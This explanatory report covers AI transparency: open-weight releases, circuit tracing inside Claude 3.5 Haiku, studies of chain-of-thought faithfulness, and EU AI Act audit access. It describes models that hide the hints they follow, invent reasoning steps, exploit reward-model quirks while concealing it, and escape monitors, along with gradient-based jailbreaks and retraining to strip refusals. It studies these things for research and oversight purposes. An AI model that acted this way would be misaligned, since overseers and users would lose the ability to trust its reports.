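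A company could also let people search its training data without releasing it. According to Liu and colleagues, any provider with access to its own model's full training data can run OLMoTrace. This would not entirely remove the legal problem, because the extracts that the search displays may contain personal information or copyrighted text.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a Stanford research centre has scored the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of transparency, each worth one point. Some indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Others cover the model itself, such as its size, architecture, abilities and risks. The rest cover how people use the model and what effects it has.

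The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Smith and colleagues report that it then fell by 17 points in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, which had new indicators and covered several companies, including xAI, for the first time. The gap between IBM and xAI is better evidence about transparency because both companies faced the same questions in the same year. Smith and colleagues add that companies remain particularly secretive about training data, including its copyright status.

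The index measures what companies disclose, whether or not outsiders can check it. A company can earn points by describing a model's architecture and test results without letting anyone download the weights or repeat the tests.

### The misuse objection

The most serious objection to publishing weights is that people will use them to do harm. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, ban users and correct faults. A developer that publishes weights can't do this for downloaded copies, and people can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. This is much cheaper than building a model. Matlin and colleagues made Olmo forget documents by training a small add-on to its weights, and others can use the same technique to remove refusals.

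Supporters of open weights reply that a release should be judged by what it adds to what a criminal could already do with search engines and public models. This argument is convincing for Olmo, because its largest model is much weaker than others that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1. It is less convincing for a model that approaches or passes the best ones available, because its release would give people new abilities and nobody could take it back. Olmo is therefore weak evidence about whether a company should publish its most capable model.

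Supporters also point out that outsiders find faults, as Goodfire did. A company could get much of this benefit by giving selected researchers private access. When published weights have a fault, a corrected version protects only the people who switch to it, and anyone who prefers the faulty model can keep using it.

The objection applies much less to the other items. Evaluation code and training logs are of little use to a criminal, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them. Training data is a harder case because it can contain personal details and dangerous instructions.

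### The competition objection

Companies also withhold information to protect their competitive advantage and avoid copyright lawsuits, according to Smith and colleagues. Collecting and filtering trillions of tokens is expensive, and a rival who got the resulting data for free could spend the money on something else. Publishing only the weights is a compromise that attracts users while keeping the training data and code private.

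Ai2 shows that full publication is possible, but its finances are unusual. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia to build open AI infrastructure for science. Ai2 does not have to earn that money back by selling access to its models. A company that has to recover its spending through such sales would need some other reason to publish its data, such as a legal requirement or customers who insist on it.

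Fear of lawsuits is a weaker argument for keeping training data secret than the cost of the data. If a company used books without permission, their authors would need the training data as evidence, and the company's interest in hiding it is no reason for the public to accept the secrecy.

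## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku turns inputs into outputs

Anyone who downloads Olmo can print every number the computer calculates between "The capital of France is" and "Paris", but there would be billions of them, all unlabeled. Anthropic has the same problem with its Claude models. It has all the code and weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. But no programmer wrote the procedure Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, so nobody at the company could look it up.

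In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published two papers on recovering such procedures. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps between a model's input and its output, whereas the experiments on Rotterdam's model linked inputs to scores and OLMoTrace links outputs to training text.

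### Why neurons are hard to read

Models like Haiku alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, for example from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position using many small units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number based on a weighted sum of its inputs.

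Most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread concepts over several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. "Texas" could set them to (1, 0), "basketball" to (0, 1) and "French" to (0.7, 0.7). This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron is active for both Texas and French, so someone who watched only that neuron could easily confuse them.

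### Training a replacement

The researchers first train a transcoder, which substitutes for the MLP layers and has units, called features, that are easier to interpret. In the example above, a good transcoder would have three features, one for each concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders that each replaced a single layer, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

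Training makes this sum as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × activity penalty

The first term measures how far the features' combined output is from the output of the original MLP layers. The second grows with the number and strength of the active features, so minimizing it keeps most features inactive at any moment. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

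Researchers have to label the features themselves. They read passages in which a feature is most active, check which next tokens it makes more likely, and write a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital". These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5 when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch this mistake because they could run every two-digit addition through the model, but nobody can test every possible input for a feature about refusing requests, for example.

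### From one prompt to a graph

Next, the researchers run the replacement on a single prompt. Its errors would build up from layer to layer, so they add a correction at each layer and position, equal to what the features missed. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine the positions it draws information from, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the corrections absorb everything the transcoder fails to capture, so the matching output is no evidence that the features are right.

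They then calculate how strongly each feature affects the others. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a sum, to which each earlier feature contributes its activity times the weight of its connection. In an invented example, "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 3 to "say Austin", so it contributes 2 × 3 = 6. "Say a capital" contributes 1 × 3 = 3, and a correction contributes 1. The total is 10, so "Texas" supplies 60%. If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the input to "say Austin".

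To find a feature's whole influence on the output, the researchers add up such products over every path. If A is a table of all the one-step shares, the table of total influences is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove points and arrows that have little influence on the output. Their usual settings remove about nine-tenths of the points and lose about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group remaining features that play the same role by hand.

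The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Haiku itself, or insert a different group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text. It is hard to tell which by testing outputs, because a model that had memorised the right capital for every large city would give the same answers.

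In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both groups then activate "say Austin". There is also a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the shortcut as well as the two steps. The researchers tested the graph by changing features inside Haiku while leaving the prompt alone:

| Change inside the model | What Haiku answers |
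|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and insert "California" | Sacramento |

Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", as the graph predicted.

The swap in the last row is the best evidence for the two steps. The researchers took the "California" features from a separate prompt about Oakland and inserted them while the word "Dallas" was still in the original prompt. A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have switched to Sacramento. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much Haiku normally relies on the two steps and how much on a memorised link. To suppress a feature, the researchers set its activity to a negative value, which never occurs in ordinary use, and swapping in places that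 were not US states required stronger insertions.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. According to the graph, Haiku follows several paths at once. One path is approximate and combines features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another handles only the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

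The two paths determine the answer only when combined. For example, if "near 92" meant 88 to 97 (a range invented for illustration), 95 would be the only number in it ending in 5.

Suppressing features for the last digit disabled the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, as expected if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. By the same reasoning, it should have answered 92 when they suppressed the 9 in 59, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. There is better evidence that the two paths are separate than for any account of how each digit arises.

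The addition-table feature was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998. Tests on arithmetic questions alone would not have shown that the model also uses this feature to predict publication years.

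When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from the many explanations in its training text, written by people who do carry the one, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Haiku would probably have given the same explanation if it had added the numbers in some other way.

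### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement by itself, without corrections. Its most likely next token matched that of the original model, a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, on 50% of the test prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still quoted this figure in November 2026. The test was demanding because the researchers chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model of 0.6 billion parameters on prompts written for that study. The two percentages mostly show how much the result depends on the choice of model and prompts.

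Other measures show how much of a graph depends on features and how much on corrections, which nobody can interpret. In one of the 18-layer model's graphs, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt, while the rest started in corrections. They also checked whether one feature's calculated influence on another predicted what happened when they removed the first feature from the original model. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Predictions were reasonably good for effects one layer later but much worse for effects many layers later.

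Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs show only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas and addition results are therefore good evidence that these mechanisms exist, but not that Haiku uses equally simple mechanisms for its other answers.

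The method fails completely on some prompts. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that someone had disguised with scrambled capitals and letters. Almost every point above the scrambled words was a correction, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features. If a model invents an answer because a feature for "can't answer" failed to switch on, the graph will not normally show that cause.

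The tests have their own weakness, because Lindsey and colleagues usually hold the model's state at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects they see before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

### Steps that the replacement hides or invents

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with the absolute value function. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one input made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the function treats it like any other. Training favors this feature because it incurs a smaller activity penalty than the three ordinary features it replaces.

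Olah's possible remedy adds a third term to the training sum. This term penalises the transcoder when small changes to its input do not affect its output as they would in the original. Adding it removed the false feature in the toy example, though Olah asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

The opposite error is to leave out a real step. The 2026 post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* gives an example, using a tiny hand-built model that decides whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The model's first layer examines each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features had memorised which combinations give "true". A graph based on this transcoder would therefore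 show one step, although the model takes two.

The activity penalty is again the cause. Once a feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating another feature adds more. In the Dallas case, a transcoder could reduce the penalty by letting "Dallas" produce "Austin" directly, without activating "Texas".

The authors also looked for this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the influence came fairly evenly from all the layers. They concede that this evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the steps Gemma actually takes. One reader wanted to see the toy transcoder fail on inputs outside its training data. Another thought that a case study in the post showed only that one transcoder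 had missed one feature. The authors replied that the training objective encourages such omissions, and that they were working on more cases.

Ameisen and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism. They chose the cross-layer design because it shortens paths, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 in their comparison, but they noted that it can hide real interactions between features, such as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforcing each other over several layers. This bias toward short paths does little to weaken the Dallas result, because it would tend to hide the "Texas" step, which the graph showed anyway. It is a bigger problem when a step's absence from the graph is used as evidence that the model skipped it.

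### Improvements since March 2025

The biggest gap in the original method was that researchers copied Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. For some prompts, the explanation for Haiku's answer lies entirely in these patterns. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, Haiku answers "B". The original graph showed only that Haiku said "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt.

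*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap four months later. The strength of attention between two positions comes from multiplying numbers at one position by numbers at the other, so the researchers could divide it among pairs of features, one from each position. For the history question, they found "correct answer" features on 1945 that drew attention to option B. In another prompt, Haiku filled in the name of an aunt, Sally, mentioned earlier. When the researchers removed the features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle from the attention calculation, Haiku offered generic aunts' names instead. However, the new method uses a different kind of feature, and effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer plain sums, so a graph may hold only for the exact prompt it came from.

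Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the Haiku experiments because the company keeps the model's weights private, but they can apply the method to models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for this in May 2025, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced public circuit-tracing tools that include attention.

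Tracing is also slow. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, but its tests covered one model and a limited set of tasks.

The most serious recent challenge concerns whether researchers need transcoders at all. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They also reappeared when researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original layer responds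 to small changes in its input, a match Olah had proposed to train for.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a simple trained correction. It matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder did. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use the correction, had found neurons clearly worse, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they left it out. Transcoders still rebuilt each layer's output more accurately and were far better at picking out specific concepts. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, while the best neuron did so for almost none.

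Neither researcher tested Haiku, so these results do not refute the findings about it. They do give reason to distrust a graph that depends on features a second training run might not produce. Lindsey and colleagues had themselves written that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best long-term tool. A later Anthropic paper, from May 2026 and listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

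### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It seems to be what the refused credit applicant wanted, a plain-language account of how the input led to the output. It also takes far less work to read than an attribution graph. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

A chain of thought, unlike Haiku's account of carrying the one, comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written, but it may still not be faithful. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph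 showed no sign of a calculation. This second finding is weaker because it relies on the absence of a calculation from the graph, and the researchers accept that they may have missed one.

In the third example, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, choosing the intermediate step to fit the user's answer. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation and didn't reveal this. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new number.

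### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for this kind of unfaithfulness without opening the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The score is

admission rate = answers that changed and whose reasoning admits the hint / all answers that changed.

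Anthropic's 2025 study used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't indicate faithfulness. The study also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints came to use them more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

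Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The admission rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models also admitted following the user's stated opinion more often (53.9% of cases) than following hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

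The exact percentages depend on how admissions are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%, but large enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is crude because text can mention a hint without disclosing that the model followed it. Still, users probably learn much less when a company hides the reasoning and shows only the final answer.

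### Preferences hidden in an email

A hint in the question is easy to notice, but models that work as agents also open emails, notes and web pages, which may influence them without the user realising. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested this on 15 models with public weights in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a model gives advice about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees and has information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The information is either a direct summary or raw material such as the user's emails, and it comes either in the user's message or as the result of a tool the model appears to have called.

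The researchers set a stricter test than Young's. It was not enough for the reasoning to mention the user's politics. It had to state a decision to tailor the answer to them. They also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

silent rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

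All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool instead of the user's message, and also when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B. The message-tool comparison is the cleaner of the two because the wording was identical, while raw emails differ from a summary in clarity as well as directness.

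Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, changing the gap between message and tool by at most 7 percentage points for any model. Gema and colleagues had two other AI models read the transcripts and look for answers tailored to the user. These monitors did worse where silent tailoring was more common. For the stronger monitor, the written reasoning helped detectably only when the preference had appeared in the user's message.

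Written reasoning can still be useful despite low admission rates. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can be very informative for monitoring even when it does not match the computation exactly. For example, a reader learns something important if the text mentions a plan to cheat. But the hint experiments show that an outside influence may be present even when the text mentions none. A loan applicant who was given a chatbot's reasoning to explain a refusal could not safely conclude that her postcode played no part just because the text left it out.

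### Checking the reasoning against the computation

Researchers have begun to use a model's internal computation to check what it writes. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Google model to use hints without saying so. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned the hints. They then applied transcoders trained on the original model to the altered one, to look for anything unusual. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a model's internal steps into words for each token it writes, and trains a classifier on them to detect where the written reasoning differs from the computation.

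Lindsey's team had also studied a harder case, a version of Claude that colleagues had trained to get high scores from the program that rated its answers during training, including by exploiting that program's known quirks. The colleagues had penalised the model for mentioning this, so it would not have disclosed the motive if asked. One quirk was that the program gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey's team found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the topic. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

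The researchers knew about the motive before they looked for it, but an outside auditor would not. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very probably miss important computations in a real audit, so finding nothing wrong would give an auditor only slightly more reason to trust the model.

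## Access to documentation, models and source code under the EU AI Act

Anthropic's researchers could look inside Haiku because the company owns it. Outsiders who want to examine a private model need the owner's permission or a law that compels access. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is such a law, and it gives some people more access than others.

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products. Others have uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation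 that uses a system.

Suppose a software vendor launches a hiring program in early 2028. The program deletes dates from each CV and sends the rest to another company's language model, which rates the applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter looks at the ten highest-rated CVs. A 58-year-old woman gets a rating of 61 and is not offered an interview.

### What the employer and the applicant learn

The employer, as deployer, receives instructions for use. According to *Article 13*, the European Commission's page with the current text of the law, the instructions must state the program's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people's fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups. The employer should therefore learn how to interpret a rating of 61, but it does not receive the formula or the code.

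*Article 86* of the EU AI Act entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that people make based on a system's output, so she has it even though a recruiter made the final choice. The GDPR right to information about the logic involved mainly covers decisions made without human involvement. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that its practical effect will be limited, partly for this reason. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right, and argues in its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions.

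The employer could tell the applicant that the lowest-rated person it interviewed got 74, but probably not why she got 61. The vendor has to describe any features of the system that help explain its output only "where applicable", so the employer may not have received that information.

### What goes into the technical file

The vendor must also keep a technical file for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include:

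- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the goal that the vendor built the system to pursue, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the architecture, meaning how the software components fit together
- where the training data came from and how the vendor selected and cleaned it
- signed and dated test reports, including tests for discriminatory effects.

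Describing the relevance of each parameter would take a few lines for a simple credit formula, but nobody could do it for a neural network with billions of weights. For a neural network, "parameters" can only sensibly mean the main inputs or settings. The list of required documentation does not include the source code or the weights.

A complete file would give an authority far more information than Rotterdam's welfare recipients had, but the vendor writes it. The Austrian credit agency D&B also described its own scoring, and its description did not seem to match the score that led to the refusal. The test reports are more useful than the general description because an authority can repeat the tests.

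### What model makers must document

The company that made the language model must prepare two sets of documents. One is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Prighter's *Annex XI* shows that this set must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. The company has to provide it only on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

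The other set is for companies that build on the model, such as the hiring vendor. The European Commission's *Annex XII* again includes the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. It leaves out the design choices and the reasons for them, so the vendor would learn how large the model is and how to connect to it, but not what its makers trained it to optimize for.

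A voluntary code of practice combines both lists in one form. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), an Italian repost of the code's transparency chapter, explains that the chapter covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI, which apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose "systemic risk". The form has tick-boxes showing who receives each item. A general description of the architecture, such as "a transformer", is enough. Authorities can get the parameter count to two significant figures, while companies building on the model need only be given a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

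Makers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents. To qualify, according to the text of Article 53 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Olmo easily meets these conditions, but so would a model whose makers published nothing about their design choices, which the documents would otherwise have to cover. Makers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

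### Which duties apply now

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start the same day. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

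| Who gets the information | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies building on a general-purpose model | Annex XII summary | August 2025 |
| AI Office | Annex XI documents, on request | August 2025 |
| AI Office | Access to the model itself | August 2026 |
| Employers using a hiring system | Instructions for use | December 2027 |
| National authorities | Annex IV file for a hiring system | December 2027 |
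| Rejected applicants | Explanation | In practice, December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will not apply until August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a hiring program as high-risk. It did not postpone a job applicant's right to an explanation, but that right depends on the classification.

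If a vendor launches its hiring program before December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover the program only after a significant change to its design. New customers could keep buying the unchanged version. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before that date and then leave the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The invented program starts in 2028 so that the high-risk rules cover it from the start.

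### When an authority may see the source code

Suppose the applicant complains to her country's market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow EU rules. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority full access to the technical file and to the data the vendor used for training and testing, which Rotterdam had refused to give reporters. A national equality body that needs the file for its work can also get it through the authority.

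Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. First, it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Second, tests and checks based on the vendor's data and documents must have been exhausted or "proved insufficient".

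The authority starts with the file, which describes the deletion of dates and reports no difference between age groups. It then makes 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation, 1990 or 2015. Suppose the program shortlists 300 of the younger versions and 210 of the older ones. This already shows that the program treats applicants differently by age and does not work as described. The authority can order the vendor to correct it. The vendor could reasonably argue that nobody needs the code to establish the fault, and the case for seeing the code weakens as the test result gets clearer.

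The two versions might do equally well in the test even though older people who actually applied were shortlisted much less often. Those applicants may have had weaker qualifications, the program may delete "1990" but miss "class of '90", or the language model may infer age from the names of old computer systems. The authority could test other ways of writing a date, but it doesn't know which ones to try.

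The two sides would probably then disagree about the second condition. The vendor could say that testing is not exhausted, since there is always another CV to try. The authority could answer that the condition is also met if tests have "proved insufficient", and that they have if they can't tell one explanation from another. The authority's reading seems better. An authority that had to run every conceivable test first would never see any code, and the words "or proved insufficient" would have no purpose.

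The code that deletes dates might be ten lines long, and a reader could quickly see that it looks only for four-digit years. Reading code works well for finding this kind of fault, as it did with the 97% rule in New York's DNA program. The authority must keep what it sees confidential, so the applicant would learn that the vendor had broken the rules but would not see the code, whereas Civio won the right to see BOSCO's code.

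If the language model is guessing people's ages, the vendor's code will contain only the request to the model and the accompanying instructions. Article 74(13) mentions source code but not weights. Elsewhere, the Act lets the bodies that certify some systems before sale ask for the trained model and its parameters, so the omission may be deliberate. An authority might still get access to a vendor's own model through its general powers to inspect products, but the vendor in this example doesn't have the language model's weights.

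No authority can have used Article 74(13) to check a hiring program against these requirements yet, because they do not apply until December 2027.

### Access to the general-purpose model

A national authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the language model can ask the AI Office for it. Article 75(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the office to supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. If the company that made the language model also sold the hiring program, the AI Office would be in charge instead of the national authority. The Omnibus gives the office sole responsibility for most systems whose makers also made the underlying model, along with the power to request source code under the same two conditions.

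The AI Office can first demand documents from a model's maker. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. The office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act, but only to check whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU from the most powerful models.

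The hiring complaint fits neither purpose well. Guessing people's ages from their CVs may be a serious fault in a hiring program, but the model's maker has no general duty to make its model suitable for hiring. The AI Office would have a better case if the maker's documents had misdescribed the training data, or if the same bias appeared in hiring programs across Europe and the model was powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

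Once the AI Office has grounds for an evaluation, it can ask for much more than a national authority can, and it does not have to exhaust outside testing before requesting source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists what the access may include: source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. Evaluators could therefore run experiments like the one in which researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Haiku. The Commission may ask for everything the company's own employees can use.

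Several details of the regulation would make it harder for companies to evade evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, so a company cannot offer an interface too slow for thousands of tests. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot see the evaluators' questions. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

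The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Neither the July regulation nor the Commission's page on the article mentions an evaluation, but legal texts would not normally record one, so this is little evidence of whether one has taken place.

### Is black-box testing enough?

Auditors disagree about how much access they need, and the two articles reflect different answers. Article 74(13) treats access to a system's internals as a last resort. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that auditors who can only submit inputs and see outputs will miss serious faults, so they also need white-box access to the weights and internal calculations. It adds a further kind, "outside-the-box" access, to training data, documentation and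 the company's own test results.

One argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights is efficiency. Suppose a model takes 1,000 input numbers, and an auditor wants to know how a small change in each would affect the output. With black-box access, she has to run the model 1,001 times, once with the original input and once for each change. With the weights, she can calculate all 1,000 effects together, as a gradient, using only a few times as much computation as a single run.

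In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of text that make chatbots answer harmful requests. With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to change one token. The gradient identifies promising changes, so the program tries only about 500 in each round. Some strings found on models with public weights also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT.

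White-box access made this kind of fault easier to find, but attackers can often succeed without it. In 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues got past the safeguards of many leading models using only the models' next-token probabilities, and for some models they did not need even those.

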